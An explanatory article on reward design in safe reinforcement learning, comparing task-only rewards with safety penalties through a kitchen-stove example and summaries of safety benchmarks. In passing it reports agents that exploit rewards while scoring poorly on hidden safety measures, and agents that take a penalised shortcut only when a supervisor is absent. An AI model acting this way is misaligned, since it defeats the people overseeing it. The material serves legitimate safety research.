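# Penalties for Unsafe States versus Task-Only Rewards in AI Safety Experiments

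## The two reward designs and the stove example

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that rates the outcome, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A designer can give reward only for finishing the task, or can also subtract reward whenever the program causes something unwanted regardless of the task, such as a collision, a spill, or a burner left on in an empty kitchen. Experiments in AI safety use both designs, often while testing a separate protection such as a filter that blocks dangerous actions. The choice of reward affects what the program learns, and it can also make the protection look more or less useful than it is.

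### The basic terms, in a kitchen

Suppose a robot cooks meals in a simulated kitchen. In the standard vocabulary, which Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, the agent is the program that controls the robot, and the environment is the kitchen. The state is everything about the kitchen that affects what happens next, such as where the pan is, whether the food is on the plate, and whether the burner is on. An action is a single move, such as lifting the pan or turning a knob, and takes one step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training changes only the policy. An episode is one run from a fresh kitchen to a final event (here, the meal reaching the table), after which the simulation resets.

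The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The agent's only objective is to find a policy with the highest expected return. Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that never end and favours policies that collect rewards sooner. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 gives a return of 0.86 if the agent collects it after 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. A discount of 0.99 can also be read as a 1 in 100 chance, at every step, that the interaction will end, so a slower agent runs a greater risk of never receiving the reward.

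### The stove

The robot earns 1 for serving the meal, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else. It can serve in 10 steps if it leaves the burner on. Going back to switch the burner off first takes 12. An unattended burner is an unsafe state, meaning a situation the designer wants avoided whatever the task, and each entry into it counts as one violation. With one factor of γ for each step taken, as in Murphy's case, the two routes compare like this:

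| Route | Steps | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 1 | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve with the burner on | 10 | 0.349 | 0.904 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off, then serve | 12 | 0.282 | 0.886 | 1 | 0 |

(The formula above leaves the very first reward undiscounted, so strictly both exponents should drop by one. That raises the two returns in the same proportion and leaves their order alone.)

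At the usual discount of 0.99, the careless route earns 0.018 more than the route that turns the burner off. Nothing in the reward refers to the stove. The careless route earns more only because the other route takes two extra steps, which reduce its discounted reward by a factor of 0.99², or about 2 per cent. Any discount below 1 gives the same ranking. At exactly 1 the routes tie, so the reward gives the robot no reason to prefer either one.

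The gap of 0.018 is small and training is noisy, so some runs might well settle on the careful route by luck. The numbers show which policy scores best under this reward, but not whether every trained robot will follow it.

The example also depends on the burner doing no damage before dinner. If the kitchen could burn down at step 8, the robot would then lose its reward, so it would learn some caution from the task reward alone. The hard cases for a task-only reward are those where the unsafe state doesn't reduce the reward, or reduces it by less than avoiding the state would.

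### Three kinds of reward, and the word "dense"

The stove reward above is a sparse task reward, which is positive when the agent completes the task and zero otherwise. Researchers usually have trouble with such rewards because they can make learning slow, a problem unrelated to safety. An agent that starts by moving at random may take a very long time to serve its first meal, and until then it has nothing to learn from.

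A safety penalty is reward subtracted when the agent enters an unsafe state or takes an unsafe action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), every unsafe state traps the agent permanently and gives a reward of −C at each step, whatever the agent does. The paper derives how large C must be for every safe action to have a higher value than every unsafe one. The stove example is milder because the robot leaves the burner on and still serves dinner, so its return includes both the task reward and the penalty. A penalty that lowers the careless route's return by more than 0.018 is enough to reverse the ranking.

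To use penalties, a designer must know in advance which states are unsafe and be able to detect them. Many designers pick the size of the penalty by hand. *ROSARL* (2023), a paper on calculating the penalty instead, argues that nobody can practically specify penalties for every task a general agent might face. This objection seems right, but it applies most strongly to harms that nobody listed, and the burner in the stove example is a listed harm.

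The third kind, the progress reward, gives small amounts for getting closer to the goal. A designer might give the robot a small reward for chopping the onions and a little more for filling the pan.

Progress rewards can go wrong in ways of their own. Murphy mentions a football-playing agent that earns reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. The classic remedy, which Murphy credits to a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues, is to build the extra reward out of a potential function Φ, a score for how promising each state is. The agent then receives

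$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from state s to state s′. Summed over an episode with discounting, the intermediate terms cancel in pairs. If Φ is zero once the meal is served, all that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for both routes. The agent gets its guidance and the best policy does not change.

For the stove this guarantee cuts the wrong way. Both returns shift by the same constant, the gap stays at 0.018, and the best policy still leaves the burner on. A well-built progress reward gives feedback at almost every step and is provably no safer than the sparse reward it replaces. (A Φ that scored "burner off" highly would not help either, by the same cancellation.)

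The word "dense" causes confusion because it commonly refers to progress rewards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), "dense reward shaping" mostly means a reward that depends on the distance to a target. Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, gives a sparse reward for completion and adds dense rewards for movement relative to the goal, as *SB-TRPO* (2025) explains. The benchmark computes its safety cost separately from these rewards.

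Elsewhere the label covers penalties too. *Holistic Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Training of Autonomous Navigation Systems* (2023) calls its whole reward dense because it returns something after each step, and it combines rewards for approaching the target with penalties for collisions and near misses. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) splits its penalties between the two labels. "Sparse" covers the penalty of 50 for a crash and the reward of 100 for arriving, while "dense" covers a penalty for driving too close to another car. *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework* (2025) describes a "sparse" scheme, then adds −10 for coming within five centimetres of an obstacle and −100 for leaving a set region. In language-model training, the distinction can be unrelated to safety. For example, *Document Reconstruction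 Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) compares two rewards for putting pieces of a document back in order, a dense one that gives partial credit and a sparse one that gives credit only for a perfect answer.

Density literally means how often feedback arrives, and a safety penalty can be as sparse as the task reward. For example, a robot might receive at most one penalty per episode, for walking away from a lit burner. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) starts from this kind of signal. A human supervisor or an automatic monitor stops the run at the first unsafe step, which leaves one label and no indication of which earlier actions led there. The method spreads that label back over the preceding steps, turning the sparse safety signal into a dense one.

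*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) formally defines reward density as the share of possible transitions with a reward above the base reward, which is usually zero. A penalty is below the base reward, so the stove reward is equally sparse with or without one. Molinghen and Lenaerts also doubt that density is a good guide to how hard a task is. They took a small map with 101 transitions, three of which reached the exit, and removed unrewarded transitions one at a time. Density rose, but an agent exploring at random found the exit less often.

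Some papers avoid the problem by listing their reward terms separately. The robot-arm reward in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) has a distance term, a progress reward, a small penalty for every step, and a collision penalty of 0.2 for each step the arm spends inside a pillar. The simulated arm can pass straight through a pillar and still reach its goal, much as the robot in the stove example can serve dinner with the burner on.

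### The reward the agent sees and the score the designer keeps

Under the task-only reward, the careless robot's return of 0.904 is the highest possible, so anyone who looked only at returns would conclude that training had gone well. The designer needs a second measurement, not used in training, to notice the burner.

The usual source for this distinction is *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper that introduced a set of small test environments. Each environment has a reward function R, which the agent observes, and a performance function R\*, which it does not. R\* measures what the designers wanted, including safety. The paper calls an environment a robustness problem if the two functions agree, because the agent may find the task hard but is rewarded for the right behavior. It calls an environment a specification problem if they differ, as they do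 for the stove with a task-only reward.

One of the environments closely resembles the stove example. The agent must cross a room to a goal worth 50, losing 1 for every step, and a box blocks the way. Pushing the box down gets the agent through sooner but leaves the box stuck in a corner. Pushing it to the right takes longer but lets the agent put it back later. The reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, but the hidden function subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall.

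Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for 20 runs each of a million steps, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms collected high reward but scored poorly on the hidden function because they pushed the box into the corner. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017), a plain-language account of the work, calls the results unsurprising, since nobody had designed these algorithms to solve such problems.

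The agents were scored on something they could not see, which raises a fair question about what the experiment proves. The paper acknowledges this objection and replies that real designers will also leave things out of their rewards, and that the goal is agents that cope when this happens. The result is weak evidence about A2C or Rainbow, but better evidence about measuring agents by their reward, because the reward curves alone gave no sign that anything was wrong.

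The reward and the hidden function still need to be separate when the reward includes a penalty. In another gridworld, a shortcut crosses a tile that subtracts 30 from the agent's reward, but only in the half of episodes when a supervisor is present. The hidden function subtracts 30 whether or not the supervisor is there. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. Similarly, a kitchen penalty that depends on a smoke alarm would not apply when the alarm was off.

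R\* covers the task as well as safety, so an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. A violation count, by contrast, is zero both for a robot that stands still in the kitchen all evening and for one that cooks, switches off the burner and serves the meal. The count therefore means little without the task completion rate.

Researchers still work this way. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text for language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) applies the idea to office-style tasks. In one task, an agent that overwrites a database schema gets a visible bonus of 2 for speed and a hidden penalty of 10 for the lost data. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robots, reports reward and safety cost as separate signals. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding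 for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without protection in a grid with lava reached a reasonable reward but committed violations throughout training.

### Safety measures other than the reward

A penalty works by changing what the agent prefers. It does not physically prevent anything, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article, points out that an agent trained with penalties may still choose an unsafe action even after it has learned. Researchers therefore add other protections, which fall roughly into four kinds:

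- A shield uses a model of the environment to work out which actions are safe, and lets the agent choose only among those.
- A safety filter lets the agent choose freely, then replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one.
- Human intervention puts a person in the loop who can stop the robot or overrule it.
- A constraint, in constrained reinforcement learning, has the agent maximise task reward while a separately counted safety cost stays under a fixed limit.

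Usage varies here as well. The survey article calls the first two pre-shielding and post-shielding, and counts both as shields. In the kitchen, a shield would prevent the robot from choosing to walk away while the burner is on. A filter would let the robot choose to walk away, but would replace that action with turning the knob. Either one can be combined with either reward.

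## Deciding when the penalty is charged

A shield, a filter and a penalty all depend on a test for which moments are unsafe. The test is simple for collisions, since a cooking robot never needs to hit anything. It is harder for a burner, because the robot can't cook without lighting it. The flame becomes a hazard only when nobody is watching it, or when the robot has finished cooking and left it lit. So whether to penalize a given moment depends partly on what happened earlier.

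A penalty that depends on how long a robot has left a burner unattended is awkward for standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. The burner could be on and the robot in the hallway either one minute or eleven minutes after it left the kitchen. If only the longer absence is penalized and the state includes no clock, the agent cannot tell the two cases apart, and the penalty seems to arrive at random. The usual remedy is to add the missing history to the state.

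### Turning a stove rule into a signal

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, work through a very similar kitchen. A user asks a household robot to prepare dinner, the robot puts water on to boil, and then a second request sends it to the front porch for a package. The robot must not be out of the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. Written as a condition that a computer can check, the unsafe state is

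$$\text{stove on} \;\wedge\; \text{agent not in kitchen} \;\wedge\; \text{elapsed time} \ge T$$

where ∧ means "and". The elapsed time carries the history. Lighting the burner does not meet the condition, and neither does a quick trip to the porch. There is a loophole if the clock restarts whenever the robot comes back, because a robot that looked in every nine minutes would never meet the condition, even with a pan boiling dry.

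Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, use a rule with no clock:

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{oven on} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\ \text{oven off})$$

Here **G** means "at every moment" and **F** means "at some later moment", so whenever the oven is on, the robot must eventually turn it off. The same template covers every object the researchers tagged as a dangerous appliance, including stoves. The robot may leave an appliance unattended for any length of time, provided it eventually turns the appliance off.

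People still have to write such rules or check a language model's attempt. Zhan and colleagues asked models to translate plain-English rules into formulas. GPT-5 correctly translated 99.3 per cent of the ordering rules, such as "turn it off eventually", but only 36.7 per cent of the rules that forbid a state outright. Across models, conditional prohibitions such as "no paper near the stove while it is on" were harder to translate than unconditional ones.

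A rule that the robot must "eventually" go back makes a poor training signal, because the robot could still do so at any step until the episode ends. A deadline solves this, and Zhan and colleagues give a version with a 10-minute limit. They do not test timed rules, however, because current household simulators don't keep time accurately enough.

Wang and colleagues track deadlines with a small state machine. It stays idle until a trigger occurs, then counts down by one at each step. It returns to idle if the required response comes before the count runs out. Otherwise, it moves to a violation state and stays there. They apply this to traffic rules, such as setting off within 10 seconds once the light is green and the road is clear. For the stove, the trigger would be leaving the kitchen with the burner on, and the response would be coming back or turning it off.

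Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, train agents on a signal of this sort. A finite-state machine follows the episode and changes state when something relevant happens. The agent sees the machine's state along with the environment's, which supplies the missing history. The machine also sets the reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} r_{\text{penalty}} & \text{if the machine is in a violation state} \\ r_{\text{task}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

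The penalty replaces the task reward instead of being added to it. In the stove example, a robot that broke the rule before serving would never receive the reward of 1 for dinner. Even a penalty of zero would reduce the careless route's return from 0.904 to 0, below the careful route's 0.886.

But the machine can never leave a violation state, so the penalty continues at every later step whatever the robot does. The robot gains nothing by going back to turn the burner off. If the penalty is below zero, the robot does best to end the episode quickly, which in this kitchen means serving dinner as soon as possible with the burner still on.

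Omi and colleagues tested the method in a grid modelled on the game Minecraft, where lava is off limits until the agent has collected wood and taken it to a workbench, for instance to build a bridge. The same square is therefore unsafe early in an episode and safe later. Their agents trained first on simple machines ("never touch lava") and then on more permissive ones. They earned about as much reward as an ordinary agent, with far fewer violations. Agents that trained only on the final, most complicated machine earned less and had more violations. In a version of the shooter game Doom, over 10 runs, the method again matched the ordinary agent's reward and had the fewest violations of the four methods.

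These results support the combination of machine, penalty and gradual training. They are weaker evidence for the value of memory, because no comparison agent received the same penalties without seeing the machine's state.

### Charging per step, at the violation, or at the end

Once there is a signal, the designer must choose when to subtract reward. The simplest scheme subtracts a penalty for every step the burner is on, which requires no memory. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per step and the food needs six steps of heat, from step 3 to step 8. A careful cook who turns the burner off straight afterwards loses 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 before discounting, for doing what the task requires. A careless cook who leaves the burner on through steps 9 and 10 loses 0.4.

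The two cooks' charges differ by 0.1. The designer could instead charge that 0.1 once, at step 9, when the careless cook walks away, or at the end of the episode if the burner is still on. With a discount of 0.99, the returns are:

| Charge | Careful cook | Careless cook | Careful cook's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.886 | 0.904 | −0.018 |
| 0.05 for every step the burner is on | 0.602 | 0.530 | 0.073 |
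| 0.1 once, on walking away | 0.886 | 0.813 | 0.073 |
| 0.1 at the end, if the burner is on | 0.886 | 0.814 | 0.072 |

All three schemes put the careful cook ahead by almost the same margin, but they differ in how careful cooking compares with never lighting the burner, which earns 0. Under the per-step charge, careful cooking earns only 0.602. If the designer raises that charge above about 0.156 per step, careful cooking has a negative return and the best policy is to never light the burner. The other two schemes don't change the careful cook's return, so a bigger charge has no such effect, at least in a kitchen where the robot can reliably avoid the violation. The per-step charge also favours undercooking, unless the task reward depends on the food being fully cooked.

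It also penalizes the careless cook too little. The episode ends when the meal reaches the table, so the careless cook receives a penalty for only two extra steps, even if the burner would have stayed on all night.

A single penalty at the moment of violation gives the clearest feedback about what went wrong, but it gives the robot no reason to go back afterwards. A designer who wants the robot to go back could penalize every step that meets the condition from Wang and colleagues, which is that the burner is on, the robot is away and the time limit has passed. The careful cook receives no penalty, and the penalties stop when the robot returns.

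Charging the penalty at the end of the episode suits a rule with "eventually" in it, since the robot has the whole episode to correct its mistake. The delay hardly matters over ten steps, but in an episode of 500 steps, discounting at 0.99 shrinks the final charge to less than 1 per cent of its size as seen from step 9, when the robot walked away. The charge also doesn't show which of the 500 steps was the mistake, and a check at the end misses any hazard that the robot created and later cleared up.

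### How household benchmarks time their checks

*IS-BENCH* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around such temporary hazards. In one example, an agent puts an apple on a dirty plate and wipes the plate afterwards. The final state looks fine, so a check at the end would pass it.

IS-Bench therefore ties each safety goal to a risky action. A "pre-caution" must hold before the action, as with the clean plate. A "post-caution" takes effect after the action. For example, once the agent turns on the stove, it must turn it off again. Post-cautions have no deadline, so an agent that leaves the burner on until its last step still passes, as it would under SENTINEL's rule without a time limit.

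The benchmark has 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 risks, about three quarters of which call for post-cautions. With only a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3 per cent of its tasks but only 33.8 per cent safely. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 90.5 per cent of the post-cautions it triggered and 30.3 per cent of the pre-cautions. Cleaning up afterwards was much easier for these models than anticipating a hazard, though they date from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones may well do better.

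In *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), a text-based simulator checks each action for hazards before carrying it out, then checks the final state for anything the agent should have dealt with, such as a lit burner or an open fridge. An average scene contains 12 possible hazards, about five during the task and seven after it. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of nine models, completed 90.12 per cent of tasks and 78.19 per cent safely when given safety guidelines, worked examples and a chance to revise its plan. No other model completed more than 65 per cent safely.

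Averaged over the models in that setting, 67 per cent of unsafe runs had hazards only during the task, 19 per cent only afterwards, and 14 per cent at both times. For Gemini, however, 62 per cent of unsafe runs came from hazards left at the end. These can include open cabinets as well as burners left on, so the figure is not a count of fire risks. The simulator also leaves out navigation, so it can detect a burner that is still on at the end but not a cook who leaves the kitchen and returns an hour later.

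A program applies these checks in both benchmarks. Zhan and colleagues' results support this choice over using a language model. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as a judge, recognised 95 per cent of the safe runs but missed nearly 83 per cent of the unsafe ones, either passing them or blaming the wrong part. They also gave each kind of verdict to an agent that could revise its plan up to three times. The share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points when the feedback listed the exact rule violations and by 5.2 when it consisted of the judge's comments.

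That feedback changed the agent's next attempt without retraining it. IS-Bench, CAPSafe and SENTINEL score agents but don't use the scores as rewards. Lu and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as future work, and Zhan and colleagues suggest using their verdicts as rewards. A designer could easily do this by subtracting reward whenever a check fails. But the check would then no longer be an independent measurement of the kind that the hidden performance function provides in the gridworlds. A fair test would need hazards that the training penalties didn't cover.

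Wang and colleagues also use their signal as a warning while the agent is running. Their monitor uses 30 recorded runs per task to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and it intervenes when that probability drops below a threshold. On household tasks without the monitor, an agent using GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.63 per cent of cases and completed 59.38 per cent of tasks. Halting the agent at the strictest threshold cut unsafe behaviour to 2.60 per cent, but completion fell to 10.42 per cent. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt instead, at the same threshold, reduced unsafe behaviour to 14.07 per cent and completion to 47.74 per cent. Much of the apparent safety of halting came from not doing the tasks. The monitor did not change the agent's policy, so these results are not evidence about what an agent would learn from a penalty.

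### Charging for the damage itself

All of these rules require someone to name the hazard beforehand. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, in *OOPSIEVERSE*, penalise the resulting damage instead. Their add-on for robot simulators gives every object a health score of 100, which falls when force, temperature or liquid exceeds what the object can tolerate. For an object at temperature T that tolerates heat up to T_hot, the damage at each step is

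$$d_{\text{therm}} = \Lambda_{\text{hot}}\,(T - T_{\text{hot}}) \quad \text{when } T > T_{\text{hot}}$$

where Λ_hot sets how quickly that object suffers. The training reward subtracts the step's mechanical, thermal and fluid damage from the task reward, with a weight w:

$$r = R_{\text{task}} - w\,(d_{\text{mech}} + d_{\text{therm}} + d_{\text{fluid}})$$

A damage-based penalty does not apply when a careful cook heats a pan, because pans tolerate heat. It also does not apply to a careless cook whose burner scorches nothing before the episode ends. The penalty therefore comes later than one for breaking a rule, and it does not cover near misses. Someone must set tolerances for each object by hand, but no one has to foresee how the damage will happen.

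Balaji and colleagues count a run as safe if the robot finishes the task and every object's health stays above 95. When a robot used reinforcement learning to learn from scratch how to place a plate, adding the damage penalty to the task reward raised safe completion from almost 0 to over 80 per cent. Safe completion also rose from 20 to 100 per cent for moving a cup of water and from 13 to 33 per cent for shelving a cereal box.

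The plate task gives the cleanest comparison. In the other two tasks, the robots started from policies that had already learned from demonstrations, so extra practice may explain part of the gain. The three tasks show that the penalty can work for knocks and spills, but none of them involved cooking, so the penalty was not tested on burners.

The benchmark includes a task called "Turn On Stove". Nvidia's robot model GR00T, which had no extra training for the task, succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts but did so without damage in only 8 per cent. The damage must have come from too much force rather than fire, because the add-on models only mechanical damage in the simulator used for this task.

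### When only the whole episode has a label

Sometimes the designer has neither a rule nor a damage model, only a person who watches each whole run and labels it acceptable or not. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) tries to infer from many such labels which steps made a run unacceptable. This is harder than the problem Gelo and colleagues address, where the run stops at the first unsafe step, so the designer knows when the failure occurred.

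TraCeS trains a neural network to predict the probability that an episode is still acceptable after each step. The network builds this prediction as a product of factors between 0 and 1, one per step:

$$\hat{P}(\text{acceptable up to step } t) = p_0 \times p_1 \times \dots \times p_t$$

A factor near 1 means the step made little difference, and a small factor means the prediction dropped sharply. Suppose the prediction falls from 0.95 after step 8 of the dinner to 0.19 after step 9, when the robot walks away from the burner. The factor for step 9 is then 0.2. The penalty for each step is the negative logarithm of its factor, which is 1.61 for step 9 and close to 0 for the others.

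Training then maximises the task reward while keeping the average total cost per episode below a limit. The limit depends on the share of episodes that the designer wants to be acceptable. If that share is 90 per cent, the limit is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so an agent that regularly walked away from the burner would far exceed it.

This approach can avoid the 0.3 penalty on the careful cook. Lit burners appear in both acceptable and unacceptable dinners, so a lit burner is weak evidence of a violation, and the steps that require heat should get factors near 1. The network also keeps a summary of earlier steps, so it can treat a burner differently once the robot has left. However, it needs enough acceptable dinners to learn the difference.

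Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated movement tasks. The simulator produced the labels from a cost with a limit of 25, and the agent saw neither the cost nor the limit. In all eight tasks in the main results, the average cost stayed below 25. Safety sometimes came with lower reward. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the agent earned 2,373 on average, against 3,008 for a standard method that had the true cost. It also needed 2,749 labelled episodes, which is fewer than half the 6,000 that a simpler method used but still a lot for a person to watch. In a small study with human labels, 100 episodes per training run were enough for TraCeS to avoid violations more often than two competing methods.

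TraCeS assumes that nothing the agent does later can undo a violation. This fits a rule against leaving the stove unattended for more than 10 minutes, because coming back after 11 minutes doesn't undo the violation. It is a worse fit for "turn the stove off eventually" if people also label unfinished episodes, which TraCeS allows. Someone who stops watching halfway through dinner might label a lit burner unacceptable even though the robot could still turn it off. For that rule, only labels on finished episodes are reliable.

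## How large the penalty must be

A penalty can be too small to change what the robot does, or so large that cooking is no longer worth the risk. Simple arithmetic gives both limits for the stove. Suppose the designer keeps the reward of 1 for serving dinner and subtracts c at the end of the episode if the burner is still on.

### The floor and the ceiling

The careless route takes 10 steps and now ends with 1 − c. The careful route takes 12 steps and still ends with 1. The careful route has the higher return when

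$$\gamma^{12} > \gamma^{10}(1 - c), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c > 1 - \gamma^2$$

With γ = 0.99, the lower limit on the penalty is 0.0199. It is low because the penalty only has to outweigh two steps of discounting. There is no upper limit because the careful cook never incurs the penalty, so a penalty of a million leads to the same best policy as a penalty of 0.02.

That changes if switching off can fail. Suppose the knob sticks one time in ten and the robot can't tell. The careful cook then pays c after a tenth of its dinners, and its expected return drops to γ¹²(1 − 0.1c). To beat the careless route it now needs

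$$c > \frac{1 - \gamma^2}{1 - 0.1\,\gamma^2} \approx 0.022$$

It also has to earn more than a robot that never lights the burner, which earns 0. This requires 1 − 0.1c > 0, so c must be below 10.

| Penalty c | Careful cook | Careless cook | No cooking | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.886 | 0.904 | 0 | Careless |
| 0.02 | 0.885 | 0.886 | 0 | Careless |
| 0.1 | 0.878 | 0.814 | 0 | Careful |
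| 1 | 0.798 | 0 | 0 | Careful |
| 5 | 0.443 | −3.618 | 0 | Careful |
| 20 | −0.886 | −17.183 | 0 | No cooking |

A penalty of 0.02 is just large enough if the knob never sticks, but slightly too small if it sometimes does. The usable range runs from 0.022 to 10, a factor of about 450, so even a designer who guesses badly will probably land inside it. Any value between 1 and 10 works however long the walk back to the stove is, because the careless return is then negative or zero and the careful return is positive. The designer still needs a rough idea of how often the knob sticks.

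The range for c narrows as the knob becomes less reliable. If switching off fails nine times in ten, c has to lie between about 0.17 and 1.11. If it always fails, no value of c works, because the careful cook is penalized as often as the careless one and takes longer. The range would be wider if the robot could check the knob and try again. If each attempt fails one time in ten, two independent attempts both fail one time in a hundred, which raises the upper limit to 100.

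The size of the penalty has an upper limit when the careful policy's expected penalty is also above zero, as it was when every step with the burner on was penalized.

Inside the range, the best policy still leaves the burner on after one dinner in ten. A penalty can only change which of the robot's available policies is best, and none of them repairs the knob. The value of c is the number of dinners whose reward one lit burner cancels, so at c = 5 it cancels the reward from five dinners. A designer who finds one lit burner in ten dinners intolerable should set c above 10 and accept that the robot won't cook.

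### A penalty that pays itself back

Not every charge for a lit burner can have this effect. Progress rewards built from a potential function Φ, which scores each state, leave the best policy alone, as Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved. Each move from state s to state s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and from any state s onwards these amounts add up to −Φ(s) after discounting, provided Φ is zero once the episode is over. The value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, usually written Q(s, a), therefore becomes

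$$Q_{\text{new}}(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \Phi(s)$$

Every action available in that state loses or gains the same amount. Their ranking doesn't move, and neither does the best policy.

A designer might try to write a stove penalty in this form by setting Φ to −0.1 while the burner is on and 0 otherwise. The formula then produces these extra rewards:

| Event | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Lighting the burner | −0.099 |
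| Each further step with the burner on | +0.001 |
| Switching the burner off | +0.1 |
| Serving dinner with the burner on | +0.1 |

The first row looks like a penalty, but the careless cook who lights the burner at step 3 gets 0.001 back on each of the next six steps and another 0.1 at step 10, when dinner is served, whether or not the stove is off. After discounting, the penalty and refunds sum to exactly zero. The careful cook's total is also zero, so the careless route keeps its lead of 0.018.

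The last row depends on Φ being zero after the episode ends. If the designer forgets this and leaves Φ at −0.1 for a finished dinner with a lit burner, the final refund shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001. The scheme then becomes equivalent to an end-of-episode penalty of 0.099, which is well above the floor. This changes the best policy, which would be a bug in a progress reward but is the purpose of a safety penalty.

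*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) also shows that any reward change without the potential form may alter the best policy, unless it only rescales the reward (by multiplying it by a positive number, for instance) or the designer knows more about the environment. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the extra rewards around any loop back to the same state must sum to zero, or the agent could profit by repeating the loop. A safety penalty is meant to break this rule, so a robot that abandons a lit burner and later restores the kitchen to its starting state does not recover the penalty c.

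### When an unsafe state ends everything

The stove calculation compared two known routes, but a designer usually knows much less, perhaps only the range of possible rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* shows how to calculate a large enough penalty from that range. The result applies to environments without randomness where an agent that enters an unsafe state stays trapped and receives a penalty of C at every step.

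The paper also treats a state as unsafe if a violation hasn't happened yet but can no longer be avoided, as when a car is going too fast to stop before hitting a pedestrian. It calls such states irrecoverable and assumes that a violation follows within some fixed number of steps, H\*. For the car, H\* is roughly the time it takes to brake to a standstill.

The proof compares the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect the highest reward, r_max, for H\* steps and then pay C forever. After a safe action, it can at worst collect the lowest reward, r_min, forever. Multiply both discounted sums by 1 − γ, and the safe action wins if

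$$r_{\min} > \left(1 - \gamma^{H^*}\right) r_{\max} - \gamma^{H^*} C$$

and rearranging gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the per-step penalty C must exceed about 0.11 if the crash comes within 10 steps, 1.7 if it can take 100 steps, and 151 if it can take 500. C rises this steeply because discounting shrinks a distant penalty while the agent collects reward until the crash. A trapped agent receives the penalty at every step forever, so even C = 0.11 amounts to a loss of about 11 when it crashes.

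As with the perfect knob, the penalty has no upper limit here, because the environment is deterministic and every safe state has a safe way onward, so the best policy never incurs the penalty. The lower bound is a worst-case figure, and a much smaller penalty is often enough. The bound also doesn't apply directly to the stove, where a lit burner doesn't trap the agent.

The paper's algorithm learns a model of how the robot moves, uses it to simulate 10 steps ahead from situations the robot has already been in, and recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. The tests used four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, without touching the ground with their heads. The task reward left out the usual bonus for staying upright, so that it wouldn't already include the safety goal. The agent earned returns comparable to those of several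 other safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations. But those methods had no model for looking ahead, so the difference can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

The guarantee for learned models assumes that the agent judges each action by the worst outcome its model considers possible. The program uses the average prediction instead, because judging by the worst outcome was too cautious in practice and discouraged exploration.

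### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* allows randomness but still requires that unsafe states end the episode, and it uses no discounting. It calls a policy safe, regardless of task reward, if no other policy has a lower chance of ending in an unsafe state from any starting state.

The paper's answer, the Minmax penalty, is the reward the agent should receive on entering an unsafe state, in place of whatever it would have received:

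$$\bar{R} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{\text{diameter}}{\text{controllability}}\right\}$$

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards for a single step. The diameter is the longest expected episode length over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. Controllability measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. Any two policies have a state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and controllability is the smallest of these maximum differences over all pairs of policies. According to the paper, it is 1 when actions always have their intended effect and 0 when the agent's actions make no difference.

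The formula comes from a worst case, much like the bound on C. A reckless policy collects at most R_max at each step and a safe one at least R_min, so over an episode the reckless policy can earn at most the diameter times (R_max − R_min) more than the safe one. Either policy can end well or badly, so the difference in their expected penalties is only the penalty times the difference in their chances of ending badly. Dividing by controllability compensates for this.

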